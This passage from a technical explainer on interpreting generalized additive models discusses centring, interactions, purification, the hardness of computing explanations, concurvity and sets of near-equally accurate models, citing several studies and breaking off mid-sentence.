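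After centring, a curve crosses zero where the input's contribution equals its average over the training data. This doesn't mean that the input has no effect there or that the risk is normal. In the invented lender's model, each late payment adds 0.5 to the log-odds. If borrowers in the training data average 1.2 late payments, a borrower with two has a contribution of 0.5 × (2 − 1.2) = 0.4. If the lender had trained the model on riskier customers who averaged three, the same borrower's contribution would be −0.5. On a chart of contributions, the two late payments would seem to count against the borrower in the first model and in their favour in the second. The difference between two late payments and none is 1.0 in both models, so differences along a curve are safer to interpret than its height above or below zero.

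Centring fixes only the vertical position of each curve. When inputs are closely related, their curves can still change shape without changing the predictions much.

### What additivity guarantees

Suppose one input changes from a to b while the others stay the same. All the other terms cancel, so the sum changes by

fⱼ(b) − fⱼ(a)

No other input appears in this expression. If the floor-area curve is 15 higher at 120 square metres than at 100, the model adds 15,000 dollars for the extra 20 square metres, whatever the house's age or location. This does not hold for inputs that also appear in an interaction term.

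In a GAM, as in a linear model, each input contributes separately, and Räz uses this property to explain why GAMs keep some of the readability of linear models. Räz describes understanding a GAM in two stages. A person first sees from the formula that the inputs contribute separately, then looks at the plot of each curve to learn what that input contributes. The plots would be of little use without the formula, because nothing would guarantee that a curve stays the same when the other inputs change.

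The plots are also exact, because each curve is the term that the GAM uses to calculate its predictions. With a complex model such as a large neural network, analysts often plot an input's average effect, which may differ from its effect in a particular case. In Räz's terms, a GAM's exact curves give strong support for understanding the model, at least one curve at a time. They do not show that floor area raises real prices by the amount on the curve. The guarantee also assumes that the other inputs can stay fixed, which may be unrealistic. For example, few people get ten years older without a change in income or health.

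### Adding log-odds is not adding probabilities

The guarantee applies to the sum, but people usually care about the probability. As in the lender's linear model, the same contribution, here +0.7, changes the probability by different amounts depending on the rest of the sum:

| Sum before | Probability before | Probability after adding 0.7 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
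| −2 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 9.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 2.3 |

In every row, the contribution of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, because e^0.7 is about 2. But a loan officer who concluded from the third row that the feature "adds 17 points" would be badly wrong about most other borrowers.

This also means that inputs can interact in their effect on the probability even when the model has no interaction terms. If a borrower has a sum of −2 and two features then add 0.7 each, the first raises the probability from 12 to 21 percent and the second from 21 to 35 percent. Whichever feature is added second raises the probability more, although both contribute equally to the sum. The model is additive on the scale of the sum, which here is the log-odds, but not on the probability scale.

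Log-odds keep probabilities between 0 and 1. Hastie and Tibshirani also found them practical because a difference in the general level of risk appears only as a constant on this scale. This is convenient in medicine, where the risk in a population is often already known and researchers want to learn what raises or lowers it.

With two possible outcomes, the direction of a curve is still reliable, since a higher sum always means a higher probability. This does not always hold with three or more outcomes, because the model calculates a separate sum for each one and turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to walk, take the bus or take the train. A longer trip adds 0.5 to the sum for the bus, 1.5 to the sum for the train and nothing to the sum for walking. The probability of taking the bus then falls from 33 to 23 percent, even though its curve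 rises with distance. The curve still shows exactly what distance adds to the sum for the bus, but anyone who reads it alone will wrongly conclude that the probability rises too.

### Units and unlike quantities

Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido's objection about units of measurement is much weaker for GAMs than for the coefficients of a linear model. Switching floor area to square feet changes the numbers on the horizontal axis but not the height of the curve for a given house. Centring also removes the problem with units that have different zero points, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit, because it measures every contribution against the average in the training data.

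By default, EBMs form their bins from the order of the values, so even replacing income with its logarithm leaves every training case's contribution unchanged. A smoothing spline lacks this property, because a curve that bends gently when plotted against income may bend sharply when plotted against its logarithm.

Units can still mislead a reader who judges a curve by its steepness, since stretching the horizontal axis makes any curve look flatter. The vertical axes are comparable as long as the plots use the same scale. Ranking the inputs also requires choosing a measure. InterpretML can use the average size of each input's contributions or the gap between the highest and lowest points of its curve. An input that has a large effect for only a few people may rank near the bottom on the first measure and near the top on the second. The ranking by average size also depends on who is in the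 data, as it did with standardized coefficients.

The objection to adding unlike quantities is harder to dismiss. As in a linear model, each term converts its input into the unit of the sum, but a curve can do this more sensibly than a coefficient. Doctors worry about both very low and very high blood pressure. A curve can assign a high risk to both, while a coefficient always assigns the lowest risk to one of them. Each term can therefore represent something a doctor recognizes, which is how much a given reading raises or lowers the risk.

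The meaning of the total to the user still depends on the field. In models of how people choose between travelling by car, bus or train, the total for each option is its utility, a measure of attractiveness that economists have used for decades. Doctors have no such concept for the total log-odds of death. Converting the total to a probability gives them a familiar quantity, but the contributions no longer add up on that scale.

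### How many curves, and how jagged

The additive form limits how inputs combine, but not the number of curves or how often each one may change direction. Räz notes that GAMs place "no a priori restrictions" on the form of their curves. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) uses data on 1,822 patients with the nerve disease ALS, with 369 possible predictors and so potentially 369 curves. InterpretML now allows up to 1,024 bins per input by default, so such a model could in principle contain almost 378,000 separate heights. A linear model with the same predictors has 370 numbers. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026), Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues use datasets with 500 to 5,000 inputs and acknowledge that viewing so many curves becomes unmanageable. Their models select a fixed number of inputs during training.

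A GAM is readable only if constraints beyond its formula keep it simple. Analysts can limit how much the curves bend, require each curve to only rise or only fall, or use fewer curves.

Analysts usually choose how much to smooth a curve by testing which setting best predicts cases left out of the fitting. This prevents the curve from following every random variation in the data, but the most accurate setting may still leave it with many bends. Hastie and Tibshirani accepted a smoother curve if it raised the estimated prediction error by less than 1 percent.

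A smoother curve is easier to describe, but it can also hide a flaw in the data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) fitted several GAMs to intensive-care data in which one input measures how well a patient's lungs transfer oxygen to the blood. Hospitals often skip this test for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average value, 332. The EBM's curve showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332, which would alert a careful reader to the problem. The spline could not drop so abruptly, and its curve was distorted between 300 and 600 instead.

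Replacing a curve with a simple formula, as Hall, Ambati and Phan suggested for cautious regulators, carries a similar risk. In data on 157 heart transplant patients, Hastie and Tibshirani's curve for age was roughly flat until 45 and then rose steeply. A quadratic cannot stay flat and then rise, so in the quadratic version, risk first fell with age. The data were too few to show which version was right.

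**Direction and curvature.** A bank may want a guarantee that its model never gives an applicant a better score for a late payment. Recommendations differ on whether to impose such a rule during or after training. InterpretML recommends waiting until after training, then replacing the finished curve with the closest one that never changes direction. If the rule applies during training, the forbidden pattern may move into the curve of a correlated input. Salvadé and Hillel (2026), in *ParamBoost*, prefer to impose the rule during training, because this finds the best model that obeys it, whereas a later correction may damage the predictions if the original curve broke the rule badly. Correcting the curve afterwards makes it easier to see what the rule changed, but training with the rule is likely to give better predictions.

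ParamBoost is a GAM whose curves are made of cubic pieces. Analysts can require these pieces to join smoothly, to rise or fall throughout, and to bend in only one direction. Salvadé and Hillel tested these constraints on about 81,000 trips in London, where the model predicts whether a person walks, cycles, drives or takes public transport. They required each option to become less attractive as its cost or travel time increased. They also let each option's travel time affect only that option's sum, which avoids the problem with three or more outcomes described above.

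| Model | Prediction error (cross-entropy, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| ParamBoost without constraints | 0.6734 |
| Smooth curves | 0.6749 |
| Smooth, with inputs assigned to their own option | 0.6744 |
| The same, with fixed directions | 0.6792 |
| The same, with fixed directions and curvature | 0.6757 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.731 |

On these data, the full set of constraints on the curves raised the error by only about 0.3 percent, and the model was still far more accurate than logistic regression. The differences between the constrained versions are too small to rank them with confidence, since Salvadé and Hillel repeated their experiments only on the smaller datasets.

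Most of the curves also kept roughly the same shape. The main exception was cycling time, where the constraints were needed to make the curve agree with the theory that longer trips put people off. That curve is therefore not evidence for the theory, because the analysts built the theory into it. They had also planned to make every travel-time curve level off on longer trips, but this did not suit bus and rail, so they reversed the requirement for those two. Readers cannot tell from the finished plots which features came from the data and which from the analysts, so anyone who publishes such curves should list the constraints alongside them.

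The simplest way to make a model shorter is to leave inputs out. Shankar and Cohen (2026), in *Genetic Generalized Additive Models*, automated this for a model of Californian house prices with eight inputs. Their search could drop an input or fit it with a straight line or a curve, and it looked for models with low prediction error and low complexity. The complexity score combined the share of inputs in use with the width of the uncertainty bands around their terms. In five runs, the models that balanced error against complexity reduced this score from 0.41–0.46 to 0.07–0.15. They predicted better than an ordinary GAM in two runs and worse in three. In one run, the search dropped the age of the houses, for which the ordinary GAM had drawn a wiggly curve that may have reflected only noise. Shankar and Cohen present the simpler models as more interpretable, but their score does not directly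 measure how much a curve wiggles, and they did not test the models on readers.

Leaving inputs out can also harm small groups. Chang and colleagues compared a standard EBM with a version that picks the most useful input at each step and so relies on fewer inputs. When predicting who earns more than 50,000 dollars from US census data, the sparser version's error was 5 percent higher overall but 19 percent higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". Its curves for race and sex were also nearly flat. A flat curve shows that the model makes almost no direct use of an input, but Chang and colleagues warn that such a model can pick up the same bias through correlated inputs. An auditor therefore still has to check whether other inputs stand in for the one with the flat curve.

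## Interaction terms and questions that remain hard

The GAM for house prices adds the same 15,000 dollars for 20 extra square metres wherever the house stands, although buyers probably pay more for them in the city centre than on the outskirts. A pairwise interaction lets the model add an amount that depends on two inputs together. The formula becomes

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

where the second sum runs over the chosen pairs. Statisticians call the one-input curves main effects.

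Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added pairwise interaction terms to GAMs because GAMs predicted much less accurately than complex models. On five regression datasets, the pairs reduced a GAM's error by an average of 16 percent, making it almost as accurate as a random forest, which averages many large decision trees. The error rate fell from 17.8 to 8.6 percent on a letter-recognition dataset, but only from 28.8 to 28.2 percent on a physics dataset. The models for datasets with many inputs were also long, with 1,000 pairs each.

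Whether two inputs interact depends on the scale on which a model adds their effects. If the price of every house is its floor area times the local price per square metre, an additive model of price needs an interaction between the two inputs, but an additive model of the logarithm of price does not, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

### How FAST chooses the pairs

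Ten inputs form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so fitting a detailed surface to every pair soon takes too much computation. Lou and colleagues developed a test called FAST that ranks the pairs with much less computation. It works on the residuals left after the main effects are fitted. For each pair, it cuts each input's range once, dividing the cases into four quadrants, and uses the average residual in each quadrant as the prediction. It tries every combination of cuts and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. The pairs with the smallest errors rank highest.

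Suppose large houses sell for 20,000 dollars more than the main effects predict in the centre and 20,000 less on the outskirts, and the reverse is true of small houses. If the four groups are the same size, the residuals average zero among large houses and zero among small ones, so redrawing the floor-area curve would not help. One cut in floor area and one in distance separate the groups, and adding each group's average residual to its predictions removes the error completely. FAST would rank this pair of features near the top. The software then fits a more detailed surface to each of the top pairs, up to the number the analyst chooses.

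FAST's four quadrants are too coarse to detect some interactions. In *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023) simulated an outcome that depended partly on sin(πx₅) × sin(πx₆). This product rises and falls several times across the range of each input, so its variations largely cancel out within a quadrant. When the inputs were correlated, FAST missed this interaction and another one involving a sine. The EBM's squared error was 0.505, of which random noise accounted for 0.25. Hu and colleagues' own method found both interactions and had an error of 0.286. It tests each pair with more flexible trees and searches again after fitting the first set of pairs.

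FAST can also select the wrong pair. If x₁ interacts with x₂ and is correlated with x₆, then x₂ and x₆ may appear to interact. In a simulation by Lou and colleagues, the model included such a false pair, but the pair's contribution shrank quickly as fitting continued. Weak interactions are harder to distinguish from false ones. In another of Hu and colleagues' simulations, false pairs that mimicked strong interactions pushed two weaker true ones out of the top ten.

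A reader can't treat the pairs in a model as a list of the interactions in the world. On data from a million home loans, Hu and colleagues' method ranked the interaction between the unemployment rate and the borrower's credit score among its top four. FAST did not select that interaction for the EBM, yet the two models predicted troubled loans about equally well.

### Reading a heat map

Analysts draw a pairwise interaction as a heat map, a rectangle with one input along each axis and colours for the size of the contribution. To find the effect of enlarging a house from 100 to 120 square metres at 5 kilometres from the centre, a reader has to combine the curve with the map:

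f₁(120) − f₁(100) + f₁₂(120, 5) − f₁₂(100, 5)

The last two terms are different at 10 kilometres, so no single number describes the effect of 20 square metres. If floor area also interacts with the building's age, the reader needs a second map.

Lou and colleagues wrote that experts can understand such plots, and illustrated this with the ten strongest curves and ten strongest heat maps from a model that ranks web pages. They did not test this claim on readers. *BAM* (2026), which proposes a simpler kind of pairwise model, argues, by contrast, that pairwise terms with complex shapes make a model hard to interpret intuitively. It therefore restricts each term to an ellipse, whose geometry a reader can read directly from the parameters.

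### Terms of every order

A GAM can include terms for three or more inputs. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) defines a GAM of order n as a sum of terms that each use at most n inputs. If n equals the total number of inputs, every function is a GAM, because one term can contain the whole function. Calling a model additive is therefore informative only if the order is low. A neural network with 30 inputs, for example, is a GAM of order 30, and splitting it into separate terms could produce more than a billion of them.

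Leaving out interactions among three or more inputs often reduces accuracy only slightly. In *Rethinking GA²Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a spline model with one-input and pairwise terms on 300 datasets, and it ranked in the top third of about 30 models. A model with only one-input terms did worse on every dataset they tried. Three-input terms required too much computation to be practical and, in early experiments, brought no significant improvement.

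This evidence has two limits. First, some outcomes depend on three inputs at once. In a simulation with two such interactions and uncorrelated inputs, Hu and colleagues found that pairwise models had errors of 0.55 to 0.57 even with 500,000 cases, compared with 0.34 for boosted trees not restricted to pairs. Second, Dimitriadis and colleagues included every pair, which means 4,950 surfaces for a dataset with 100 inputs, too many for anyone to read.

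### One function, several sets of effects

Suppose two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous together. Let x₁ be 1 for patients who take drug A and 0 for everyone else, and define x₂ the same way for drug B. A model gives each patient a risk score of x₁x₂, which is 1 for patients who take both drugs and 0 otherwise. Written like this, the model has an interaction but no main effects.

Now let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of patients who take each drug, and centre each input by subtracting its average. Multiplying out shows that

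x₁x₂ = p₁p₂ + p₂(x₁ − p₁) + p₁(x₂ − p₂) + (x₁ − p₁)(x₂ − p₂)

The right-hand side gives every patient the same score as before, but drug A now has a main effect with a slope of p₂, the average of x₂. If half the patients take drug B, the slope is 0.5. If 90 percent take it, the slope is 0.9, although the prediction function is the same. The table breaks down the score of a patient who takes both drugs, assuming half of all patients take drug A.

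| Term | As first written | Centred, 50% take drug B | Centred, 90% take drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Main effect of drug A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Main effect of drug B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Interaction | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three columns describe the same model, but a doctor could conclude from the first that drug A does nothing by itself, and from the last that drug A matters far more than drug B and that the interaction is negligible. Without an interaction, centring would only move a curve up or down, but here it also changes the slope.

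*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that even the type of interaction is ambiguous. One model might predict an effect when a patient takes both of two drugs, and another when the patient takes at least one. If the four combinations of taking or not taking each drug are equally common, both models reduce to main effects plus an interaction that depends only on whether the two inputs are equal. This interaction has the same size in both models but the opposite sign.

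### Functional ANOVA and purification

To get a unique answer, Lengerich and colleagues give the main effects everything that they can express. What remains is a pure interaction, meaning variation in the outcome that no smaller set of inputs can explain. This is the rule behind functional ANOVA, an older statistical method for splitting a function into a constant, main effects and interactions. For a pair of inputs with a limited number of values, it requires that

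Σ_b w(a, b) f₁₂(a, b) = 0 for every a, and Σ_a w(a, b) f₁₂(a, b) = 0 for every b

Here w(a, b) is the weight given to cases with x₁ = a and x₂ = b, usually their share of the population. The weighted average of every row and every column of the interaction table must be zero. Once the weights are fixed, only one set of terms meets these conditions, except in degenerate cases.

Lengerich and colleagues' purification algorithm reaches this form by moving amounts from one term to another, without changing any prediction. For the two drugs, with equal weights, the interaction table starts as (0, 0) for patients without drug A and (0, 1) for patients with it. The second row averages 0.5, so the algorithm subtracts 0.5 from both its cells, leaving (−0.5, 0.5), and adds 0.5 to the main effect of taking drug A. The columns now average −0.25 and 0.25, and the algorithm moves these amounts to the main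 effect of drug B. This leaves the rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), and every row and column averages zero. With unequal weights, correcting the columns can make the row averages nonzero again, so the algorithm repeats both steps until almost nothing is left to move. Finally, it centres the main effects and moves their averages into the intercept.

Purification can prevent serious misreadings. In a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices, the raw interaction between latitude and longitude seemed to place the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This effect came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco, and purification removed it.

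The result still depends on the weights. Lengerich and colleagues tried weighting all combinations equally, weighting them by their share of the training data, and a mixture of the two. Equal weights count rare combinations as much as common ones, while shares from the training data are unreliable for rare combinations. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the choice barely changed the curve for age but visibly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that was part of many interactions. Lengerich and colleagues consider the true distribution of patients the correct choice but acknowledge that it is seldom known. Even if it were, two hospitals with different patients could use the same model and correctly report different main effects for it.

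Correlation between inputs also makes interactions hard to separate from main effects. If the true function is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ and the two inputs are nearly equal, x₁x₂ is nearly the same as x₁². Hu and colleagues point out that main effects fitted first will then absorb part of the interaction. The main-effect curves look quadratic, and the heat map shows a weaker interaction than the true one.

Taking drug A changes a single patient's score by x₂, which is 1 if the patient takes drug B and 0 otherwise, however the analyst divides the function into terms. Comparing two complete predictions is therefore safer than reading a main effect by itself when the input is also part of an interaction.

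### Four questions about a model's decisions

Some questions about a GAM are hard to answer even when each term uses only one input. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan and colleagues studied how much computation several of these questions require for such models. Four are especially relevant to a reader.

A minimum sufficient reason is the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a sum of at least zero, and an applicant's sum is 1.0. Changing an input to its worst possible value would lower the sum by 1.5 for the debt ratio, 0.8 for late payments, 0.6 for income and 0.3 for years in the current job. If the debt ratio and late payments stay fixed, the other two inputs can lower the sum by at most 0.9, which is not enough to reverse the approval. The debt ratio and late payments are therefore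 a minimum sufficient reason, since no single input guarantees approval.

The minimum change is the smallest number of inputs that must change to alter the decision. For this applicant it is one, because a bad enough debt ratio alone would lead to a refusal.

Shapley values divide a model's output among its inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when that input becomes known, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs. In a GAM without interactions, if the inputs are independent, this is the height of the input's centred curve. If there is an interaction, Shapley values divide its contribution among the inputs involved. For the patient who takes both drugs, in the population where half take each, drug A gets its main effect of 0.25 plus half of the interaction's 0.25, for a total of 0.375.

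An input is redundant if changing it never alters the decision for anyone. This can be hard to see from a plot. Suppose three yes-or-no inputs add 2, 4 and 6 points for a yes, a fourth adds 0.5, and the lender approves applicants with at least 5 points. The first three inputs can only produce even totals, so the highest total below the cutoff is 4, and adding 0.5 still leaves it short. The fourth input is therefore redundant, even though its curve isn't flat.

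The table shows the main pattern of the results. A question is "easy" if an algorithm can always answer it in polynomial time, meaning time that is at most a fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. A question is "hard" if no such algorithm exists, assuming standard conjectures are true.

| Question | Each input has a short list of values, any type of curve | Continuous inputs, spline curves | Continuous inputs, neural or tree-based curves |
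|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Minimum change | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Shapley value, regression | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Shapley value, classification | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Redundant input | Hard | Easy | Hard |

The first two questions depend on finding the lowest and highest points of each curve. If the curve is a short list of values, a computer can check them all. If it is a spline, the computer can calculate the turning points of each cubic piece. It then only has to sort the inputs by how far they could move the sum, as in the loan applicant example. A curve produced by a neural network generally has no such shortcut.

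The result for tree-based curves matters less in practice than it appears from the table, because InterpretML's EBMs work with bins and so belong in the first column for these purposes. Bassan and colleagues recommend dividing inputs into bins to make hard questions easy.

Shapley values are harder to compute for classification than for regression because the output is a yes or no. An input's effect depends on whether the other inputs have brought the sum close to the threshold, so calculating its average effect amounts to counting the input combinations on each side of the threshold. If each input has a short list of values, rounding the model's numbers makes the counting feasible. A lender could also explain the log-odds sum instead of the decision, which would reduce the problem to the regression case.

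### What worst-case hardness means

All the "hard" entries depend on P ≠ NP or a similar conjecture. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most experts believe the two differ, but no one has proved it. If P and NP were equal, several of these entries would become "easy".

Hardness also concerns the worst case as models grow, so it doesn't determine how difficult a particular small model is to analyze. Ten inputs have only 1,024 subsets, and if each input can take five values, there are about 9.8 million possible cases. A computer can check all of these quickly. Forty inputs have about a trillion subsets, and checking them one by one soon becomes impractical, though a particular model may have a structure that allows a quick answer.

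Experiments with neural additive models, which are GAMs whose curves are small neural networks, support this. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) computed minimum sufficient reasons on three datasets, letting the remaining inputs vary only within a limited distance of their actual values. Although the problem is hard in theory, the computation took an average of 36 seconds per case on breast cancer data and 318 seconds on credit data from FICO.

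They also tried checking each curve at 1,000 evenly spaced points instead of proving where its lowest point lies. On two credit datasets, only 31 and 25 percent of the resulting explanations were sufficient. A plot of a neural network's curve is also drawn from sampled points, so a reader can miss a narrow dip that would reverse a decision. Plots of splines and step functions don't have this problem if the software draws every piece.

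Interactions make the search for a minimum sufficient reason much harder. Without them, a computer can find the worst value of each input separately, but when an input appears in several terms, the worst value for one term may be the best for another. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, give an example in which x₂ appears in two terms. If x₂ is 0, the terms are −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they are 3 and −2. The total is 1 in both cases, so x₂ cannot change the decision. Adding each term's worst value gives −4, which wrongly suggests that it can. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the search can be as hard as for an unrestricted neural network, even if no term uses more than a fixed number of inputs.

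The problem becomes manageable again if the interactions link the inputs only into small, separate groups. On nine datasets, Refaeli and colleagues compared neural additive models restricted in this way with models that included every pairwise interaction. The restricted models' test scores were at most 1.1 percentage points lower, and on the FICO data they were 1.6 points higher. Analysts who want to answer such questions therefore have a reason to keep interactions few and separate.

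## Why equally accurate additive models draw different curves

Purification settles how to divide a single prediction function into main effects and interactions. A different ambiguity arises when two different functions give the same predictions for every case in the data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. One model has the curves 3x₁ and −2x₂, and another has 0.5x₁ and 0.5x₂. When both inputs equal x, both models predict x, so they are equally accurate. But with x₁ fixed, raising x₂ lowers the prediction in the first model and raises it in the second.

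Correlated inputs cause the same problem in linear models, but a GAM has more freedom because the whole shape of each curve can change. Adding any function h to the curve for x₁ and subtracting it from the curve for x₂ makes no difference to the prediction whenever the two inputs are equal. The curve for x₁ can therefore have any shape, as long as the curve for x₂ compensates.

The two models disagree only about cases that break the pattern. If x₁ is 10 and x₂ is 0, the first predicts 30 and the second predicts 5. Test data from the same source contain no such cases, so an accuracy test cannot show which model would be right. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested additive models on unfamiliar cases by removing whole regions from the training data of 40 datasets. Their spline model lost less accuracy in those regions than LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree program. But the inputs and the outcome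 were still related in the same way there. The researchers did not test what happens when a correlation in the training data later disappears or reverses.

### Concurvity

Concurvity is the condition in which curves of the other inputs can nearly reproduce a curve of one input. Zhang and colleagues write it as

hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ Σ hⱼ(xⱼ), summed over all j other than i

Adding any multiple of hᵢ to the curve for xᵢ and subtracting the same multiple of each hⱼ from the other curves then hardly changes the model's predictions. In the example above, hᵢ and hⱼ are the same function and the match is exact.

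Checking the inputs for ordinary correlation can miss this. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) simulated an input x₁, distributed symmetrically around zero, and a second input x₂ = |x₁|. The two are uncorrelated, because x₂ is the same when x₁ is −2 as when it is 2, but a V-shaped curve for x₁ reproduces x₂ perfectly. Although the outcome was equal to x₂, a neural additive model used both inputs, and their contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

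Concurvity can arise even from a single measured quantity. The forecasting program NeuralProphet adds a daily and a weekly curve, both functions of time. Any pattern that repeats every day also repeats every week, so a flexible weekly curve can contain a daily pattern that the daily curve cancels. When Siems and colleagues made both curves very flexible, the model fitted the data well, but the curves had rapid swings that largely offset each other. The program's simpler default curves did not have these swings, but they fitted the data less well.

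An approximate relation between inputs can cause the same trouble. Zhang and colleagues used a simulation in which x₅ was the square of x₃ plus a little noise, and the outcome depended directly on x₁, x₅ and x₆. A neural additive model with those three inputs had an error of 0.528, of which noise in the outcome accounted for about 0.5. When x₃ replaced x₅, the error was 0.539. Each figure varied by about 0.01 between runs, so an analyst could easily choose the second model and conclude that x₅ plays no role.

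When two inputs are nearly equal, only the cases in which they differ help separate their curves. If x₂ is always within 0.1 of x₁, the predictions of the first two models in this section never differ by more than 0.25. Detecting such a difference in a noisy outcome would take many cases.

### Measuring and penalizing concurvity

Siems and colleagues measure concurvity in a fitted model by calculating the contributions of each input across all cases and correlating them for every pair of inputs:

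R⊥ = average over all pairs of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))|

The score runs from 0 to 1. Both models from the opening example score 1 because their two contributions always rise together or move in exactly opposite directions. Siems and colleagues train the model to minimize its prediction error plus λR⊥. A larger λ puts more weight on keeping the contributions uncorrelated.

They tried this on simulated data in which the outcome depended only on x₁, with 40 random starting points for each setting. When x₁ and x₂ were independent, the penalty made little difference. When their correlation was 0.9, the penalized model usually relied on x₁, which was correct. When the two variables were identical, the starting point determined which one the model relied on.

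On the Californian house prices, the penalty reduced the score from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the prediction error by about 10 percent, which Siems and colleagues consider acceptable. The number of households and the population of an area had made large contributions that mostly cancelled out, and the penalty made both contributions small. The importance of most inputs also varied less across 60 random starts. But for closely related pairs such as latitude and longitude, the penalized model tended to favour one input in some runs and the other in the rest.

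Zhang and colleagues object that the penalty makes an arbitrary choice look like a finding. If inputs x₁ and x₂ are identical, a model that uses only x₁ is no better supported than one that uses only x₂. The score is low for both models because it measures correlation between the fitted curves, and a flat curve doesn't correlate with anything. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the data are any less ambiguous.

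They also point out that uncorrelated contributions can still depend on each other. In the simulation with x₁ and its absolute value, the penalty reduced the correlation from 0.92 to −0.03, but Siems and colleagues noticed that one contribution was now roughly the absolute value of the other. Zhang and colleagues found a similar nonlinear dependence in their own simulation and suggest penalties that can detect it. A stricter penalty would separate the curves more fully, but the choice between equally accurate models would still depend on something other than accuracy.

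### Different fitting methods on the same data

Every fitting method involves such choices, whether or not the analyst knows it. In 2021, Chang and colleagues compared nine ways of fitting additive models on ten datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a patient who died, above a random negative one. Curves sometimes contradicted each other even between methods with nearly equal average AUCs: 86.6 percent for EBMs and for another method based on boosted trees, 86.5 for splines, and 86.4 for FLAM, which penalizes jumps between neighbouring values.

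One dataset covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and comes from an investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending. The spline model showed a strong effect of race on this risk. The sparse version of the EBM, which picks the most useful input at each step, showed almost no effect of race and was slightly more accurate. FLAM, like the spline model, showed a strong effect of race, but it showed no effect of time in custody, whereas the spline model's predicted risk rose steeply with time in custody.

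The standard EBM also showed a clear effect of race. As in the census data on income, the nearly flat curve in the sparse model may only mean that the model captures the effect through correlated inputs.

Chang and colleagues also compared the two EBMs' prediction errors (cross-entropy) by group:

| Group | People | Standard EBM | Sparse EBM | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.49% |
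| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | +0.72% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | −0.02% |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 | +1.45% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.48% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.26% |

The 6.48 percent increase is much larger than the overall 0.49 percent, but it comes from only 31 Asian defendants, so a few unusual cases can move the average. For the even smaller Native American group, the sparse model did better. Removing race from the standard EBM raised the error for Asian defendants by a similar 6.08 percent. This is consistent with the race input helping to predict their outcomes, but it isn't independent confirmation because it concerns the same 31 people.

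Chang and colleagues tested which methods drew the right curves by simulating data whose true curves were known. They kept the real inputs, fitted several kinds of additive model, and used each fitted model to generate new outcomes, so its curves were the true ones for that dataset. Each method tended to recover the true curves best when a model of its own kind had generated the outcomes. In the intensive-care data, both tree-based methods drew an abrupt jump in the risk of death at a systolic blood pressure of 225 even when the true curve was smooth. Splines, by contrast, smoothed over real jumps, often while predicting well. Of the main methods, splines had the largest gap between their rank on accuracy and their rank on recovering the true curves.

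More recently, *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) compared several methods of fitting an additive model, including backfitting, penalized neural networks and boosted trees, and reported that the methods that converged agreed on the curves. This suggests that the curves don't just reflect the quirks of one program. But methods can also agree because they share a bias, as the two tree-based methods did on the jump at 225.

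### Sets of near-equally good models

An analyst can examine all the models that fit almost as well as the best one, a collection called the Rashomon set. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) trained 92 EBMs to predict demand for rental bikes from up to five inputs. They varied the number of bins and interactions, which inputs were left out, and which curves had to move in one direction. The models predicted about equally well, but some had curves with a few broad steps, while others had detailed, jagged curves.

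Trying out settings finds only some of the good models. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, approximate the whole set for GAMs with step-shaped curves. They score a model by its prediction error plus penalties for large steps and for many steps, and call it good if its score is within a chosen margin of the best, for example 1 percent. Once the positions of the steps are fixed, a model is just a list of heights. The score is bowl-shaped as a function of these heights, so the good models form a single connected region around the best one. Zhong and colleagues approximate this region by an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each height:

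(ω − ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω − ω_c) ≤ 1

Here ω is the list of heights, the matrix Q determines how far the ellipsoid extends in each direction, and ω_c is its centre.

The ellipsoid is long in directions where the heights can change a lot without much harm to the score, and concurvity creates such directions. Take a simplified model with one weight for each of two nearly identical inputs. Suppose its score exceeds the best possible by

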